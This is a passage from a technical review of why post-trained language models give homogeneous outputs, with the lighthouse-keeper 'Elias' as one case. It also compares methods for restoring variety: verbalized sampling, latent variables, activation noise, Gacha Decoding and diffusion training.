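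Stories have no correct answers to count, so this method can't divide the loss of diversity. A language model acting as judge preferred stories by Think and Instruct to the base model's more than 97% of the time, but those stories were also more alike.

*Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) argues that the desirable amount of variety depends on the task. A maths problem can have several methods but one answer, whereas two stories should differ in plot. When a language model judged variety by criteria suited to each task, its scores correlated with human ratings at 0.93, compared with 0.81 for measures based on embeddings and 0.67 for those based on vocabulary. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) treats both too little and too much variety as departures from a target distribution that training can correct.

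### Do people prefer familiar text?

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace much of the narrowing to the people who rate answers for preference training. They argue that raters favour text that feels familiar and easy to read, a tendency they call typicality bias. In their model, the reward $R$ for an answer $Y$ to a prompt $X$ is

$$R(X, Y) = Q(X, Y) + \alpha \log p_{\text{base}}(Y \mid X)$$

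where $Q$ is the answer's real quality, $p_{\text{base}}$ is the base model's probability for it, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. Preference training maximizes the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the base model. The best distribution under this objective is proportional to $p_{\text{base}}(Y \mid X)\, e^{R(X,Y)/\beta}$. Substituting the biased reward gives

$$p^*(Y \mid X) \propto p_{\text{base}}(Y \mid X)^{\gamma}\, e^{Q(X,Y)/\beta}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

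Training therefore raises the base probabilities of equally good answers to the power $\gamma$, which has the same effect as sampling whole answers at a temperature of $1/\gamma$. Suppose four equally good jokes have base probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.2$, $\gamma$ is 4, and the probabilities become 72%, 23%, 5% and 0.3%.

Zhang and colleagues tested for the bias on 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct. The more probable answer got a higher rating for helpfulness, with an estimated $\alpha$ of 0.57 or 0.65 depending on which base model supplied the probabilities.

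This is clear evidence that ratings rise with probability, but it doesn't necessarily show that raters are biased. Two answers can be equally correct while one is clearer, and clear writing may also be more probable. The estimates use the log-probability per token, while the theory uses the probability of the whole answer, so the estimates don't directly predict how much sharpening to expect.

Typicality bias also can't directly explain variety lost before preference training begins. In the same paper, the variety of poems from Tulu 3, another openly documented model, fell from 45.4% for the base model to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning, and then to 10.8% after preference training with DPO. More than two thirds of the drop came during supervised fine-tuning. The bias could contribute indirectly if the fine-tuning examples came from models that had already been through preference training,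 but the experiments don't test this.

### Elias the lighthouse keeper

Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, tried to trace one case of repetition back to the data behind it. They gave four models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI, five plain prompts such as "Tell me a story". Of the 20,000 stories, 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words. "Lighthouse" appeared in 51% and "keeper" in 48%, and 27% had a character called Elias. The other words included the names Mara and Elara and jobs such as clockmaker and librarian.

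These words are not common in what people write, as their rates per million words show:

| Word | Generated stories | Published novels | Pre-training fiction | Post-training fiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
| Lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |

The last two columns come from OLMo 3, the only one of the four models with public training data. They suggest that post-training is the source, and the words are more common in its later stages. At least one of the 11 words appears in 3.0% of the stories used for supervised fine-tuning, 8.0% of those used for DPO and 10.9% of those used for reinforcement learning.

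Preference data is therefore a plausible source of the lighthouse stories, but the words aren't frequent enough in it to explain their dominance in the models' stories. A model that copied its post-training stories in proportion would use one of the 11 words in about 4% of stories, or 11% at most. Something in training must have amplified them. Hamilton and Mimno suspect that models learn to avoid the copyrighted characters and adult content that fill many of the other stories, which would leave Elias as a safe choice, but they have not tested this.

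Typicality bias doesn't explain the case well either. It should push a model towards the base model's most probable outputs, and a name as rare as Elara is unlikely to be one of them. Elara also appeared by accident in Zhang and colleagues' work. They asked for stories beginning "Without a goodbye", and all three of their examples of ordinary prompting continue with "Elara vanished".

### Asking for several answers at once

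Raising the temperature adds little variety when a model is nearly certain of its choice. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested prompts where every option should be equally likely, and more than 94% of calls returned the same option. The gap between the scores of the first and second choices sometimes exceeded 14 nats, or odds of about 1.2 million to one. A temperature of 2 would halve a 14-nat gap to 7 nats, leaving odds of about 1,100 to one.

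The same models can describe the distribution they fail to sample from. Verbalized Sampling uses this ability by prompting a model for five responses, each with a numerical probability, drawn at random from the full distribution. A variant limits the responses to the tails, with probabilities below 0.10. Zhang and colleagues reason that the most likely reply to "tell me a joke" is the most typical joke, while the most likely reply to a request for a distribution is a varied set.

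Measured by embeddings, poems, stories and jokes were 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied with this prompt as when the model was asked for one at a time. After DPO, the Tulu 3 model's variety stayed at about 30% with this prompt, compared with 10.8% with ordinary prompting. Answers to questions such as "Name a US state" also covered more of the valid options, and nearly all remained correct. In simulated conversations about giving to charity, the donations were closer to those people had made. Larger models gained the most, and smaller ones lost some quality.

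The probabilities may not be the part that matters most, however. Human raters also scored outputs from a prompt that simply asked for a list, on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Task | One at a time | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, asking for a plain list accounts for nearly all of the gain in diversity, but for poems and stories, adding probabilities seems to help. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* found no benefit from adding probabilities on simple questions with many answers. When GPT-4o could give up to 50 answers, a plain request for all the answers covered 90% of the valid ones, compared with 84% for a version with probabilities. The two were almost equal with a small Llama model.

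Asking for several answers in one list increases variety because an autoregressive model conditions each new answer on the ones it has already written and can avoid repeating them, which it can't do across separate calls. A chatbot that needs only one reply can write a list of five and pick one at random, which puts the random choice outside the network.

Jiang and colleagues tested a different sampling rule, but most of the similarity remained. They see decoding methods and training as two parts of a solution. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the loss of variety "cannot be addressed at inference time alone", but the intervention they tested was suppressing the model's reasoning before it answered, not asking it for several answers.

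Prompts recover only part of the variety, though. Thennal D K and Hatzel showed models all the earlier stories for a prompt and asked for one as different as possible, but the new stories were still much closer to one another than to human ones. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked models for unusual metaphors, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that a language model could classify, but the number of different ideas did not rise significantly.

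### Is this the problem of 2016 again?

Large language models still partly have this problem. In them, as in encoder-decoder models, a common output crowds out many others that are just as good. Beam search did this by looking for the most probable reply. Typicality bias, to the extent that it operates, does something similar during training by raising probabilities to a power.

However, changing the decoding rule no longer solves the problem. An early chatbot that always answered "I don't know" often had better replies lower in its list of candidates, and a different rule could select them. Post-training moves most of a model's probability to a few kinds of answer, so sampling mostly returns those.

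Current models' outputs are also bland in a different way from those of Li and colleagues' chatbot, which gave the same empty reply to many different messages. A current model gives a detailed and relevant answer to each request, but its answers to the same request are similar, which people notice only when they ask again or compare answers with others. Pooled distinct-n could easily miss this similarity.

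The case for blaming narrow outputs on deterministic networks is weaker than it was in 2016. The base, Think, Instruct and RL-Zero versions of Olmo 3 share one architecture, and none has a latent variable. Two of them give varied answers and two do not, so the loss of variety must come from training rather than from the lack of a latent variable. Adding a latent variable or noise might still help to restore the variety.

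## How is variability added to large transformer models?

If post-training leaves a model with too few kinds of output, a new source of randomness might bring some of them back. Researchers have tried latent variables, noise in the model's internal vectors, and random choices in the prompt. Sampling tokens is already random and requires nothing extra, so a fair test has to compare these methods with sampling at the same output quality.

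### Training the latent variable from the start

Fleuret's Free Transformer includes a latent variable from the first training step. The largest version has 8 billion parameters and 32 layers, and each token's 16-bit latent code is added after the 16th layer.

The encoder, which picks the codes during training, shares those 16 layers and adds one of its own, so the model needs only about 3% more computation than a standard one. In that extra layer, every position uses the same learned query vector instead of one based on its own token. This is meant to stop the encoder from copying each token into its own code, and to make the codes capture properties of the whole text.

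A free-bits limit on each token's KL term controls how much information the codes can carry. On the task where each line contains a run of eight identical letters, a limit of 1 bit per token still let the model write correct lines. At 8 bits, the codes stored the whole line, and the model often wrote several short groups of letters instead of one run.

The full-size language models failed in a similar way at 4 bits per token, where both their training loss and benchmark scores collapsed. An ordinary 8-billion-parameter model reached a loss of 1.8 nats per token, or about 2.6 bits. A 4-bit limit is therefore enough to store the whole text in the codes, while the 2-bit limit, which caused no collapse, is too small.

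Fleuret then trained two 8-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens, one standard and one with a limit of half a bit. The last two columns average the scores over the final third of training, because individual scores fluctuate.

| Benchmark | Standard, final | Free, final | Standard, average | Free, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 0.268 | 0.299 | 0.245 | 0.256 |
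| MBPP (programming) | 0.428 | 0.440 | 0.396 | 0.421 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 0.321 | 0.331 | 0.280 | 0.296 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 0.592 | 0.623 | 0.567 | 0.596 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.707 | 0.748 | 0.689 | 0.733 |

The gains on MMLU and CommonsenseQA are about the same either way. The HumanEval+ gain is less certain, since it is five of 164 problems at the end of training and only about two on average. On the other 11 benchmarks, the final scores differed by at most about one point.

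These benchmarks all measure accuracy, so they don't show whether a new draw of $z$ changes the story or reply. The training loss doesn't settle this either. Between the limits that worked, from a quarter of a bit to 2 bits, the loss differed by only about 0.01 nats per token, so the decoder made little use of the extra allowance. But over a 200-token reply, 0.01 nats per token adds up to 2 nats, enough to choose among about seven equally likely topics. Redrawing $z$ under greedy decoding on open-ended prompts would show whether it has this kind of effect.

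### Adding a latent variable to a finished model

Training a large model from scratch is expensive, so it would be cheaper to add $z$ to an existing one. Altabaa and Lafferty (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models*, split a finished model into two parts. A router $r(z \mid X)$ reads the input and draws a strategy, and a generator $g(Y \mid X, z)$ writes a solution that follows it. Together they should reproduce the distribution of the original model, $p_{\text{base}}$:

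$$p_{\text{base}}(Y \mid X) \approx \int r(z \mid X)\, g(Y \mid X, z)\, dz$$

This has the same structure as a CVAE, with the router as the prior and the generator as the decoder. A third network, used only in training, infers $z$ from the input and a solution.

Unlike in a normal CVAE, the generator starts as a copy of the base model and trains on the base model's own samples, so it already fits the data perfectly without $z$. The standard ELBO can't improve on that fit. In Altabaa and Lafferty's experiments, the KL term collapsed while the solutions remained valid.

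Their objective makes two changes. It measures reconstruction as a fraction of the base model's loss, and it gives more weight to tokens that the base model found hard to predict:

$$\frac{1}{c}\,\mathbb{E}_q\left[\sum_t a_t \big(-\log g(y_t \mid X, z, y_{<t})\big)\right] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, r)$$

Here $c$ is the base model's average loss per token, and $a_t$ is the weight of token $t$. The reasoning is that a solution becomes predictable once its strategy is clear, so the surprising tokens are probably where the model chose between strategies.

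Suppose a solution has ten tokens. The first token reveals which of three equally likely strategies the solution follows, so its loss is $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$. The other nine have a loss of 0.01 each. If the weights are proportional to the base model's loss, the first token has 110 times the weight of any other.

| Use of z | Standard ELBO loss | New objective, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.19 | 1.00 |
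| Identifies the strategy | 1.19 | 0.11 |

Most of this difference comes from reducing the weight on the KL term, which is an old remedy. With equal weights on all ten tokens, the new objective would still fall to 0.19. At $\beta = 1$, ignoring $z$ would again give the lower value, 1.00 against 1.10. But in tests on randomly initialized models, the standard ELBO did poorly even at $\beta = 0.01$. Putting the most weight on the easiest tokens also made the results worse, so the choice of tokens seems to matter.

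Altabaa and Lafferty tested the method on six kinds of synthetic problem, each with three known strategies. For example, a model can solve $3x + 6 = 21$ by subtracting 6 first or by dividing by 3 first. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on these problems, froze them and then added $z$.

To test whether $z$ represents a strategy, they drew it for one problem and reused it on another of the same kind. If the model ignored $z$ and used the three strategies equally often, the two solutions would share a strategy a third of the time. The match rate was close to this with the standard ELBO and much higher with the new objective, while the solutions stayed valid. However, in models trained on all six tasks, the same region of $z$ could stand for different strategies in different tasks.

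The validity and matching scores can't rule out a loss of variety, because a model that always added numbers from left to right would score perfectly on both. Training on the base model's own samples makes such a loss unlikely, but a direct check would compare how often each strategy appears before and after training.

Even if the method works perfectly, it adds no variety, because it is designed to preserve the base model's distribution. It could add control, since a user could draw $z$ evenly instead of from the router and so see strategies that the model rarely uses. Altabaa and Lafferty leave this for future work.

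### Exploring with z in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning needs varied attempts, because a model can't learn from a solution it never tries, but it also tends to remove variety gradually. In *LaDi-RL*, Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attribute part of this loss to exploring one token at a time, which often produces the same solution in different words. They explore with a latent variable instead, and their work comes closer than Fleuret's to a direct test of variety in a large latent-variable model.

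In this model, $z$ is a block of 64 vectors that summarizes a line of reasoning. An autoencoder first compresses written solutions into such blocks. A diffusion model then learns to produce a block from random noise and the question. Finally, a language model writes the answer from the question and the block.

A wrong answer could come from a bad plan or from a good plan badly written up, so the system draws four plans for each question and writes four answers from each plan. The average reward of a plan's four answers trains the diffusion model, and the differences in reward among those four train the model that writes the answers. During training, a force also pushes the plans for the same question apart.

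The comparison below uses Qwen3-8B on programming problems. GRPO is a standard reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to a question and reinforces the better ones. The last column shows the share of sampled solutions that GPT-5 judged to be distinct strategies.

| Method | Solved in 1 attempt | Solved in 128 attempts | Distinct strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 60.6% | 76.4% | 29% |
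| GRPO | 67.7% | 73.2% | 18% |
| Latent variable, one-step sampler | 35.2% | 44.6% | 40% |
| Latent variable, diffusion | 77.1% | 86.1% | 52% |

GRPO raised accuracy on the first attempt but solved fewer problems than the base model within 128 attempts. The diffusion version improved on the base model in every reported result, so its extra variety did not reduce accuracy.

The last column is not enough by itself. The one-step sampler's solutions were more varied than the base model's, but far fewer were correct. The sampler learned its blocks with a squared-error loss. This loss favours an average of several valid plans, just as it favours grey pixels in video prediction, and the average may not be a workable plan.

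Another result suggests that drawing new plans is more useful than writing several answers from one plan. With four answers in training, accuracy on the first attempt reached 68.5% when each answer had its own plan and 63.5% when all four shared one.

This is good evidence that a latent variable can help at 8 billion parameters, but it doesn't isolate the effect of $z$. The final system differs from GRPO in its training, its architecture and the way it separates the plans. The count of strategies also includes variety that comes from sampling tokens. Programming problems have answers that a computer can check, so the results may not carry over to stories or conversation.

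### Noise in the activations

Adding noise to a trained model's internal vectors requires no further training. *Noise Steering for Controlled Text Generation* (Khalid, Shapsough and Zualkernan, 2026) tests this method on five small models that can write Arabic. The models had to write stories of at most 60 words for testing young children's reading. Repeated plots would spoil the test, and hard words were not allowed.

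The most reliable version added Gaussian noise to the output of most layers. Models differ in the size of their internal vectors, so the noise's standard deviation was 0.175 times each model's typical value. The noise was strongest at the first token and faded to zero as the story went on, so the model could change the plot early and still meet the requirements.

They measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many clearly different items a set contains:

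$$\text{Vendi} = \exp\left(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\right)$$

The $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the matrix of similarities between items, divided by the number of items. If four texts are two pairs of duplicates, and the pairs have nothing in common with each other, the eigenvalues are 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, and the score is 2. Each model wrote 50 stories per method, and a language model rated their quality out of 10.

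| Model | Vendi, no noise | Vendi, noise | Quality, no noise | Quality, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B | 7.14 | 8.42 | 7.23 | About the same |
| Fanar 9B | 8.47 | 8.61 | 7.97 | 8.33 |
| AceGPT 8B | 9.95 | 10.23 | 5.78 | 5.11 |
| Jais 8B | 4.71 | 7.09 | 8.08 | 6.97 |
| Phi-4-mini | 10.45 | 11.64 | 4.64 | 3.67 |

Variety rose for all five models, but only ALLaM became clearly more varied without losing quality. Fanar also kept its quality, but its gain in variety was tiny.

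Khalid and colleagues also compared the noise with sampling at a temperature of 1.8. The high temperature worked badly for most models. With top-k sampling, 84% of AceGPT's stories broke down into repetition or nonsense, and ALLaM's stories rose from a third-grade to a sixth-grade reading level. But for Jais, where noise added the most variety, the high temperature achieved about 70% of the gain from noise with no loss of quality (a Vendi score of 6.37 and a quality score of 8.18).

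A temperature of 1.8 is also extreme, and a more moderate setting, such as 1.2, would have been a stronger baseline to compare with the other four models. The results show that noise can be safer than a very high temperature, but not that it works better than well-tuned sampling.

The effect of the noise also depends on where it enters the model. Noise in the token embeddings, before the first layer, ruined all of Phi-4-mini's stories and 22% of those from ALLaM and Fanar, while noise in the layer outputs ruined none. Nobody had trained these models to use the noise, so there is no reason to expect a given draw of it to correspond to a particular plot, as a draw of $z$ is supposed to.

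### Random choices in the prompt

Randomness can also come from outside the network. The simplest method is to put a random string in the prompt and tell the model to base its reply on the string. Unlike the seed-conditioning of Nagarajan and colleagues, this needs no special training.

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gacha Decoding*, give the random choices a meaning. Their method is named after Japanese vending machines that dispense a random toy, and it works as follows:

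1. The language model lists a few decisions that would shape the reply. For a story, these might be the setting, the main character and the narrator.
2. It lists different options for the first decision, and a random number generator picks one.
3. It lists options for the next decision that fit the choices so far, and the generator picks again.
4. After the last decision, the model proposes several complete plans, and the generator picks one.
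5. The model writes the reply from that plan.

Geng and colleagues describe the plan as a latent variable. Anyone can read it, and it needs neither an ELBO nor a recognition network. Four decisions with ten options each give 10,000 combinations, far more than a model could list at once. The choices also open up new options, since a story set in ancient Rome can involve gladiators or a conspiracy in the senate.

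The table gives results for Claude Opus 4.8, with 256 replies per prompt. The Vendi scores count only replies whose quality is at least 95% of the average for direct sampling on the same prompt. The other columns include all replies. Language models judged whether chat replies were valid and rated the stories from 0 to 20.

| Method | Chat: Vendi | Chat: valid replies | Stories: Vendi | Stories: quality |
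|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling | 1.84 | 95% | 5.53 | 15.2 |
| Random string | 2.89 | 98% | 6.14 | 16.5 |
| Verbalized Sampling | 4.10 | 95% | 6.91 | 14.1 |
| Random persona | 5.54 | 94% | 8.37 | 15.7 |
| Plain list | 7.87 | 89% | 5.65 | 11.8 |
| Gacha Decoding | 13.12 | 80% | 11.84 | 17.3 |

For stories, Gacha Decoding produced more variety and higher quality than direct sampling. Given a prompt for a horror story about a Singapore apartment, it produced several stories with second-person narration, which none of the other methods did in 256 attempts. It may have had one unfair advantage over direct sampling, because its planning prompt lists the eight attributes used to score variety, such as genre and setting. The rival prompting methods received the same list, so the list can't explain Gacha Decoding's lead over them.

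In chat, Gacha matches the quality of direct sampling only after its replies are filtered. Without a filter, one Gacha reply in five was invalid, compared with one in twenty for direct sampling. With GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, more than a third of Gacha replies were invalid. The method is better suited to producing many ideas, when the user can discard the bad ones, than to giving a single reliable answer. It is also slower, because making four decisions takes about seven model calls per reply.

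With GPT-OSS and 512 replies per prompt, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 increased the chat Vendi score only from 2.62 to 3.06, while Gacha Decoding reached 15.01. In a smaller test with 128 replies, switching to greedy decoding lowered Gacha Decoding's score only from 10.08 to 9.62, while the score for plain lists fell from 7.62 to 4.71. Nearly all of Gacha Decoding's variety therefore comes from the random number generator.

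Asking the model to choose at random can't replace the generator. When Claude Opus 4.8 picked from its own lists, the Vendi score for chat fell from 10.61 to 5.34, because the model kept picking options near the middle. Drawing each decision independently lowered the score less, to 7.96.

Among Qwen 3.5 models with 2 to 35 billion parameters, those that followed instructions better gave less varied chat replies under direct sampling but more varied ones with Gacha Decoding. This fits the finding that models can describe a distribution much better than they can sample from it.

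### Noise in diffusion models

In a continuous diffusion model, every text starts as random noise, so that noise already plays the role of $z$. The model turns it into text over many steps, refining all positions at once. These models can still lose variety, depending on their training.

Meshchaninov, Shabalin and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem when they trained an encoder together with the diffusion model in *How to Train Your Latent Diffusion Language Model*. The encoder turns text into vectors, and the diffusion model learns to recover those vectors from noisy versions. The easiest way to make recovery trivial is to shrink all the vectors towards zero, but this also destroys the information in them. Simple joint training produced text with little diversity.

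Their main remedies resemble those for posterior collapse. They trained the encoder only to preserve the text at first, and phased in the influence of the diffusion loss over 10,000 steps, much as KL annealing does with the KL term. They also added noise to the decoder's input so that very small vectors would be useless to it. Compared with other diffusion language models at about the size of GPT-2, the resulting model had a better trade-off between perplexity and entropy and ran 2 to 13 times faster. This comparison doesn't show an advantage over sampling from an ordinary language model.

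*Noise Your Prompt* changes how diffusion models are trained. They normally learn to restore a noisy response given a clean prompt. Here, most training examples have a prompt as noisy as the response, and the model learns to restore both. This makes the model less likely to tie each prompt to a single response. The prompt is clean at generation time, so the method adds no randomness then.

One test was the N-Queens puzzle, where the model gets a board with some queens already placed and has to add the rest so that none attacks another. A puzzle may have several solutions. On a 10 × 10 board, 20 attempts per puzzle found 73.8% of the valid solutions on average, up from 50.6% with clean prompts. The share of correct attempts also rose, from 86.2% to 98.3%. However, the networks were small, and the baseline was the same diffusion model with clean prompts.

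Coverage depended heavily on the details of the noise. When the prompt and response had independent noise levels, coverage was only 51.7%, hardly better than with clean prompts. A sampling method that makes the model rely more on the prompt generally improved accuracy but reduced coverage.

Results on language tasks were mixed. With models of 57 and 132 million parameters, noisy prompts gave a better trade-off between quality and variety in news summarization, even compared with more strongly regularized models. In open-ended dialogue they had no significant effect, either with 3.38 million training pairs or with 191,000, about as many as in the summarization test, so the amount of data can't explain the difference. A possible reason is that a remark determines its reply much less than an article determines its headline, so the dialogue model has less of a tendency toward one fixed output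 for the noise to counteract.
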